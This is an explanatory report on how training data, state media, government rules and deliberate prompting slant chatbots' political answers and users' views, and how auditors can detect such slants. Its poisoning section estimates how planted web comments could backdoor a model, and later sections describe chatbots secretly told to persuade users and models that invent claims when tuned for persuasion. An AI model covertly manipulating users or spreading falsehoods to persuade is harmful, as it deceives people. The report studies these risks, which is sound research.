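When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a mixed system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

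The 80% measures how often the answers were more favourable, and a small change of tone counts as much as a reversal. As in the Grokipedia experiment, the model was trained on the political text last, and this training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Waight and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely the test resembles the training of a commercial model.

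The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers also shifted somewhat. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should favour China's government more when users write in Chinese.

### The same question in two languages

To test this prediction, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, chose the one more favourable to its subject. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other subjects.

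When a language model judged answers to a larger set of questions, it rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was bigger for the larger GPT model and the larger Claude model. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but their answers about Britain and the United States were not consistently more favorable.

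People who write in Chinese may like China more than people who write in English do, which could produce a gap without any state involvement. The results for Russia and North Korea make that explanation less likely, because patriotism wouldn't explain favorable views of other countries. But state media may also have shaped what Chinese writers sincerely think of those countries, and the audit can't separate the two.

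The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the party, and got the same result. The team also classified a sample of Chinese users' political requests to ChatGPT. About half asked it to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% asked for information or opinions. Many people who receive the slanted text therefore haven't asked the model to assess the government.

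These models are now obsolete, so the team reran the audit in 2026 on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, reports that every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers, which makes it less likely that one judge's preferences explain the result.

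### Thirty-seven countries

If press control causes the gap, the gap should appear in other countries too. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, which excludes languages such as Spanish, where any one government controls only a small part of the text. For each country, the team asked about 134 questions on its leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

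Where the press was less free, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than their answers in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little or were slightly harsher in the national language. The pattern was nearly the same when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. *Cross-National Audit* found the same pattern in newer models.

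Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways. Some, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with little text online, and a model that writes a language poorly might give vaguer and therefore milder answers. The team checked this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear, so general mildness in those languages doesn't explain it. Another possible explanation is that critics of these governments mostly write in Russian or English, for reasons that may or may not involve censorship.

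Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, that each has more benign explanations, and that their collection of state-coordinated text captures only part of what a government does to its media. The experiment with Llama shows that such text can shift a model, and the audits show the expected gap in commercial models. But nobody has trained a commercial model with and without state media, so the size of the effect on commercial models is unknown. A developer could also hide the gap without removing the influence, for example by translating every question into English first.

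The team has no evidence that any government was trying to influence language models. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that regulators and researchers had spent the previous year warning about censorship in Chinese models. American developers picked up some of the same state-approved text just by collecting Chinese web pages.

### Could a government plant text on purpose?

Governments already use automated accounts to post comments for people to read, and crawlers may collect those comments too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such comments would end up in a training corpus. They replaced existing comments in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps that produced Olmo 3's corpus.

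Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived when a program extracted the plain text. The pages then had to pass three sets of filters, of which general rules kept 28.8%, the English-language filter 40.4% of the rest, and the quality filter 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying these gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of all pages. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. The planted text did not make a page much less likely to pass the filters, which judge whole documents and don't separate an article from the comments beneath it.

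Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need roughly 6,300, if the sites accepted every comment.

Changing the opinions a model expresses takes more text than planting a backdoor. Graf's team trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora in which a tiny share of the text favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The table shows how often the largest model assigned a higher probability to the favoured company's version of a sentence.

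| Planted share of tokens | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Planted text clearly shifted the base model's preference, even at one token in 100,000. But ordinary fine-tuning on text that didn't address the subject removed most of the effect. It removed more of it in larger models, which is reassuring because commercial models are much larger than any of these.

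The table gives shares of tokens, whereas the 0.13% is a share of pages. A planted comment averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens. If each affected page held 1,000 tokens and one such comment, an attacker who tried every page in Common Crawl would supply only about 0.007% of the tokens, and no campaign would reach that many pages. For now, comment sections look like a practical way to plant a backdoor but a poor way to change the political views a large chatbot expresses in English.

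Models may be easier to influence in a smaller language. Graf and colleagues point out that a campaign could fill a larger share of the text available in that language, and a government that also controls the newspapers would start with an advantage. However, their estimate depends on one published pipeline, and a site's defences against automated posting would lower it.

### What China requires of developers

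China also imposes rules on those who train models. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of the technology and to protect national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations.

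Services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of national virtues, and must not produce content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The same article requires developers to prevent discrimination by race, sex or faith, including when they select training data. Other articles require them to get training texts from lawful sources and take steps to improve the texts' "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". A developer that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can demand to know where a service's training data came from and how people labelled it.

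According to The Decoder, the final rules were milder than an April 2023 draft, which included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Regulators can still order corrections and suspend a service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for these general duties. It is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and copyright infringement. The table gives its main thresholds.

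| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing a source | Do not use a source if over 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| After filtering | At least 96% of the texts pass when people check a sample, and 98% when software does |
| Test questions | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | It refuses at most 5% |

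The 5% limit applies to whole sources, which the standard defines as a website, a supplier or a dataset. If inspectors judge 6% of a Hong Kong newspaper's articles harmful to national unity, the developer must reject the whole newspaper, including its weather reports and football results. At 4%, the developer may collect it and filter out the offending articles. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to avoid any source with regular political reporting, even if nearly all its articles are acceptable. The limit was already in an October 2023 draft, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

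Another clause requires developers who need foreign texts to combine them "reasonably" with domestic ones, but the standard gives no ratio. It counts texts from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign.

The limits on refusal are less obvious but may matter more. The standard rules out a chatbot that declines every political question, which a cautious developer might prefer. It requires a set of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, which must cover China's political system, image, history and heroes. The answers must also avoid the 31 risks, including harm to the national image. To pass, a model needs an acceptable account of these subjects, and a developer can hardly provide one without choosing training texts or example answers for that purpose.

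It is uncertain how binding the standard is. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official registration process, so a company that ignored it would presumably have trouble registering a public chatbot. The editors of an English translation from Georgetown University doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts because its companies release new models so quickly. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported the regulator's statement that Doubao, Qwen and two other leading chatbots had tightened their review of training and output content. It gave no figures for what they had removed.

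Some of these requirements, such as those on privacy and discrimination, would be uncontroversial anywhere. The political ones are open to a serious objection because they can conflict with the requirement that training data be truthful. They forbid content that harms the nation's image, and accurate accounts of the 1989 massacre do harm it. A company therefore risks suspension for including such accounts and very little for leaving them out.

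### How Chinese models answer

Waight's team compared DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with GPT-4o on questions about China. A language model rated DeepSeek-R1's answer as more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese.

The newer DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a better clue to the cause, because its answers about China are strongly favourable even in English. Its English answers call the political system a "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own phrase. As a result, its Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time in the 2026 audit. Compared with other models in the same language, V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer, equivalent to doing so in about 98% of comparisons.

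State media in the training data should affect answers in Chinese more than answers in English, as it did in the experiment with Llama. A slant that is just as strong in English probably comes from post-training on approved answers instead. China's standard would encourage such training, but the audit can't prove that DeepSeek was following it. The company may also train on far more Chinese text than its American rivals do.

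The evidence on refusals is harder to interpret. V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in that audit and 33.6% in the 37-country test, where GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more than V4 Pro in the first audit (23.8%), which Chinese regulation can't explain. Models that refused questions about foreign leaders often cited a policy of not interfering in other countries' affairs. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of censorship unless we also know which questions a model refuses and how it responds to comparable ones.

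The 2026 audits also excluded every question that a model refused to answer in either language. This makes sense for comparing tone, because a refusal usually lost to a real answer in the original method. But if a model refuses the questions most embarrassing to a government, the remaining answers don't show what it is withholding. An answer that mentions a protest but leaves out the deaths would still be included, and a judge of favourability would record only that it was more favourable to the government than the other answer.

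### The American order against "woke AI"

The United States has instead used the government's power as a customer. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they should be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

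The order's stated aim is that people should be able to rely on what a model tells them. As an example of the problem, it cites a model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold on the private market.

The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A developer can make them easy to find out about by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A slanted model could therefore comply if its developer described the slant openly.

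In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and to obtain basic documentation from the seller, including a summary of the model and its acceptable-use policy. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

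Buyers normally set requirements for what they buy, and an agency has good reason to want accurate answers. But the order names only one political side's dogmas. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, argued that the order would push companies to drop their efforts to reduce bias, which would make their models less accurate. Companies unsure what officials will count as ideological may also avoid a subject, even where the evidence is clear.

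Truth and neutrality may also conflict, since the experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests that a model trained to be truthful will not necessarily score as neutral. An official who wants both has to decide which matters more, or question whether the test measures neutrality correctly.

| | China's rules | The US order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
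| Training texts | Limits on sources, filtering, and explanations to regulators on request | No list of permitted or forbidden sources |
| Answers | Refuse some political questions and answer others acceptably | Be truthful and neutral, or disclose the slant |
| Penalty | Correction orders, suspension and possible prosecution | Loss of the contract and the cost of removal |

A company can avoid the American requirements by not selling to the government, but a company that rejects China's rules can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Both sets of rules can still affect people they don't formally cover, because developers prefer to train one model for everybody. An American company could limit this effect by giving federal users a separate system prompt. China's rules don't cover services offered only abroad, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers suggest that foreign users may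 get much the same political answers as Chinese users.

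## Do slanted models change what people think?

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which people use slanted models and are then asked for their views. In most of these experiments, people's views shifted towards the model's side. The shift was largest when a model openly argued a case to people who were paid to listen, and very small in the one long test of hidden persuasion during everyday use.

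### Suggestions while people write

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that started this line of research. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their sentences, and the researchers used a hidden prompt to make it explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. They also tried fine-tuning, but the resulting models didn't consistently express the intended opinion.

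People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Both effects are small by the usual convention, and the team did not repeat the survey later to see whether the effects lasted.

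Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned towards the assistant's side. The assistant doesn't seem to have persuaded people gradually either, since the groups' posts already differed in their first sentences. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

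A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated the test with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that views moved by about half a point on a five-point scale. The suggestions had less effect when people only read them as fixed text, which supports the idea that writing matters. But the views of people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, so adopting the model's words can't fully explain the effect.

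### Partisan chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans consult a chatbot before making political choices. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four departments, showed the chatbot their plan and could then revise it. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot moved about 8.4% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal one moved about the same share in the opposite direction.

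The results were less consistent in the other task, which covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The conservative chatbot reduced both parties' support for policies that liberals usually favour, but the liberal chatbot did not raise it any more than the neutral one did. The neutral chatbot itself moved people to the left on these subjects, so there was less room for a further shift. The conservative chatbot had no significant effect on Republicans' support for conservative policies.

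*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested the lean that models already had, whereas Fisher's team had told the models which side to take. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 695 registered voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, for five exchanges each. A control group of 240 people wrote down their thoughts instead. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden.

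Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead among voters rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than the average because small changes were enough to make undecided people favor him. After adjusting for participants' initial scores, Biden's average was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than in the control group, depending on the model.

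It is less clear that the models' slant caused this. Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly and moved undecided voters most, but it moved Trump supporters least. Some of these supporters complained about its bias and became firmer in their support for Trump. The experiment had no politically neutral chatbot for comparison. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that something else about the conversations, such as their tone or the information in them, could have changed people's minds.

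Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that a model's own position matters. They measured models' positions on particular policies, then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy with a model. The voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's position.

### Why persuasive models make more false claims

Other researchers have tested how far chatbots can shift people's views when used deliberately to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with more than 2,300 people taking part in the American experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for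 Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points out of 100 compared with a control group. In a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect of an earlier GPT-4o conversation remained after a month.

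Hackenburg's team found that the number of checkable claims a model made strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models personal information about the user added less than half a point.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time under other instructions. The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

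| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use made-up information (Llama 405B) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

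The last row suggests that falsehood is a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, since inventing facts didn't make the model more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a model asked for ever more claims runs out of accurate ones and starts "grasping at straws". An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the figures were 22.1 claims and 29.7%, or between six and seven false claims.

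The first row is the most relevant to how a trainer could steer users' opinions. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Choosing replies for their predicted effect on opinion also produced more false claims, even though nobody rewarded the model for lying.

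People can also act on what a chatbot tells them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A slanted model could therefore get one side's supporters to act without changing anyone's views, an effect that a survey of attitudes would miss.

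### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these experiments guaranteed that a political conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when political conversations have to arise naturally. They built a general chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

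Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the team estimates that the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

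One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. This can't be the full explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the argument, and people whose usual conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

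The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the team measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many users had last seen a hidden argument days or weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as in Hackenburg's study, it would be about 0.14 after a month, which is twice the effect of hidden persuasion on those who received it, rather than five times. This estimate is rough because the studies covered different subjects and countries, but fading probably explains a good part of the difference.

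### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, most people who wrote with a slanted assistant didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. The bias in Fisher's partisan chatbots was easier to spot, and 54% of users recognised it. Their opinions shifted about as much as those of users who didn't recognise it, though this comparison is weak because the groups were small and not randomly assigned. Velez's users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

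The evidence on warnings conflicts. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that usually argued against their views. Some first read that models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side. This warning cut the shift in opinion by 48%, and telling people which side the chatbot would take added nothing measurable. But the percentage depends on how the results are combined. The warning reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points out of 100, and people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter.

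*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether warnings about bias make ChatGPT less persuasive. The 2,144 participants each held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued against it. A general warning about bias had no effect, but a warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party, with details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, reduced persuasion by 28%. Participants who read this second warning wrote more and argued back more.

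That warning also made people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. Of those who read it, 22% abandoned their misconception, compared with 34% of those who didn't. A warning that makes people distrust a model can't by itself help them tell a slanted answer from a correct one.

In the larger autocomplete study, warnings before or after the task made no difference. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that people resist when they believe somebody is trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned a motive, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning described bias as an unintended flaw. People who accept half a sentence from a writing assistant may not feel that anyone is trying to persuade them, even after a warning.

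The evidence so far suggests that knowing about AI offers little protection against slanted models. In Fisher's experiment, people who said they knew more about AI than most changed their views less, but only in a few of the comparisons. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that familiarity with language models, following the news and interest in politics made no difference.

### Prompted slants and trained ones

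Most of these researchers produced the slant with a prompt, and several made it strong on purpose. A slant from training data is usually weaker, but it can affect many subjects at once and appears when users raise a political question themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A general slant could therefore reach a larger share of conversations than the arguments about basic income did, without the model changing the subject.

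Potter's and Aldahoul's teams tested slants the models already had, but none of these experiments compared the effects on users of two copies of the same model trained on different texts. Researchers could do this with the copies of Qwen3 that Elbouanani's team trained on Wikipedia and Grokipedia. So far, the evidence that training data changes what a model says comes from different experiments than the evidence that models change what users think.

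Most sessions also lasted only minutes, with one chatbot and nobody to contradict it. Velez's participants kept reading the news and talking to other people for eight weeks, which may be another reason their views changed so little. But all of the experiments, including Velez's in the United States, took place in countries where critics of the government can publish freely. None tested people whose government controls both the newspapers and the text a model learns from, and who therefore have fewer chances to hear the other side.

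## How can outsiders find out how a model was steered?

What outsiders can establish about a model's slant depends mostly on what they have access to. Anyone can question a chatbot, and anyone can examine the parameters of an open-weight model, but very few developers also publish the training data. Whatever their access, outsiders can easily blame the training data for an answer that came from a web page the chatbot retrieved a few seconds earlier.

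### Searching and tracing an open corpus

When a developer publishes its corpus, outsiders can count how often a phrase, a name or a website occurs in it. The main difficulty is its size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexed the 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data, used to train a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. A program can then find them much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

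The tool searches the training data for passages that match parts of the model's answer word for word. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, giving priority to long ones with uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds. For an OLMo answer that included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool displayed web pages containing the same words, and a user could check whether the pages were trustworthy.

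A match proves that the words were in the corpus, but not that the model got its answer from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion. Many of the documents are only loosely relevant. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document for each answer at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. A synonym in a news story would break a match in the same way. If a slant comes from what thousands of differently worded articles emphasise, there may be no long match at all.

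### Estimating the influence of one document

To learn whether a document caused an answer, a researcher would ideally retrain the model without it and compare. For OLMo 2 that would mean 3.2 billion training runs, one per document. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the change in the loss for a small change in that parameter. One small training step on document d changes the loss on answer a by approximately

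ΔL(a) ≈ −η ∇L(a) · ∇L(d),

where η is the size of the step and the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the loss on the answer falls, so the document made the answer more likely. If they point in opposite directions, it made the answer less likely. Influence functions, the classical method, refine this estimate by allowing for the rest of the training data.

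Liu and colleagues say that influence functions take too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens, so they matched words instead. *TRAK* (2023) tested a different way of attributing answers to training data, on a much smaller problem. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a set of abstracts, picked out the facts it got right only after fine-tuning, and checked whether the method could find the abstracts that stated those facts. This is a reasonable test, but the abstract that states a fact most clearly may not be the one that taught it to the model.

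These estimates require both the parameters and the corpus. They also work better for tracing facts than slants. A model may have learned someone's birthday from two or three pages, but a political lean probably comes from a great many documents, each with a tiny influence. Retraining with a whole source swapped, as Elbouanani's team did with Wikipedia and Grokipedia, tests more directly how a source affects a model's slant.

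### Making a closed model complete a phrase

Even if the developer keeps the training data secret, an outsider can use the phrase-completion test that Waight's team applied to Chinese state media, because it requires only access to the model's answers.

A success is strong evidence that the model has seen the text, because it is very unlikely to happen by luck. Suppose a model that had never seen the text had a 30% chance of guessing each of the next ten words. It would get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. The auditor can't tell from the test where the model found the phrase, since other sites may have copied it. The auditor also has to turn off web search, or the model may look the phrase up.

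A model's failure to complete a phrase is much weaker evidence than a success, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. The commercial models in Waight's study completed fewer than one in ten of the phrases. Suppose a model can complete 5% of the phrases it was trained on. An auditor who tries 20 phrases from a newspaper in the training data will still get no completions 36% of the time.

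### Why omissions are hardest to detect

That asymmetry makes it hard to find what a trainer left out, because an excluded text leaves no phrase to recover. With enough attempts, an auditor could still notice that a whole newspaper is missing. If a model trained on the newspaper reproduced 5% of the phrases tested, it would fail on 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time. But the auditor has to know that 5% is the right rate for that newspaper. That rate depends on how widely other sites copied its articles, how thoroughly the trainer removed duplicates and whether post-training taught the model not to recite.

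Partial exclusion is even harder to detect. If the trainer dropped half the newspaper's articles, the auditor should expect about 10 completions from 400 phrases instead of 20. Ordinary uncertainty about the baseline could hide a difference of that size. The test can't detect the removal of a single article.

In the earlier example, a corpus left out seven of ten painkiller trials. To discover the gap, an outsider has to get a list of all ten from another source, such as a public registry, and ask the model about each. If the model answers accurately about the three successful trials but none of the failed ones, the pattern is suspicious. It could also have an innocent cause, since websites may have given the successful trials more attention.

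An auditor could search an open corpus to confirm that the seven reports are missing, but the search would not show whether a filter removed them or the crawler never found them. To find out, the auditor would need the collection as it was before filtering.

### Asking the same question twice

Auditors can measure a slant without knowing anything about the training data. They ask a question twice and change one detail, which for Waight's team was the language. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites another study in which a model's political orientation shifted significantly with the language of the question.

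*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests models by asking about international conflicts, then asking again with the two countries swapped. A language model acting as judge compares each pair of answers, scores five kinds of bias from 0 to 3, and names the country that any inconsistency favours. A refusal counts as bias only if the tested model refuses one version and answers the other. Because the judge might itself be biased towards some countries, the researchers had it rescore some pairs with the country names hidden, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing its scores.

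*Clash of Languages* (2026) pairs requests to argue for and against the same position and measures the gap in how much a model hedges or refuses. The gap is zero for a model that adds three caveats to every argument on either side, but not for one that adds them only to arguments against a policy.

Different answers to mirrored questions are good evidence of unequal treatment if both versions deserve the same answer. Swapping the countries in a question about an invasion may make a true premise false, and a model should then respond differently. Even a well-matched pair can't show whether the difference came from pretraining, post-training or a system prompt.

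### Slants that came from the web

An observer could easily mistake the results of several audits from the American midterm elections of November 2026 for evidence about training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

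The percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot. ChatGPT cited one of the sites in 17 of its answers, Claude in 12 and Grok in seven. Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning sites in 20, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may not reflect a bias towards the Democrats. Some of the sites were very new. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on 30 May 2026, so models trained before then could only have found it by searching.

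NewsGuard chose the sites in advance, so the 48.2% probably overstates how often an ordinary voter's question leads to one. The company also has a financial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that labels news sources in chatbots' answers. Still, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports a similar finding for ChatGPT. Google's products did not promote the sites in that investigation, which suggests the choice of search system matters.

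A new site can become a major source for chatbots within months. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI agents to build the Ballot Brief, a site that profiles thousands of candidates, and he had chatbots in mind as readers. When *The Washington Post* asked chatbots for a voter guide for an address in every American county, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75% (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*).

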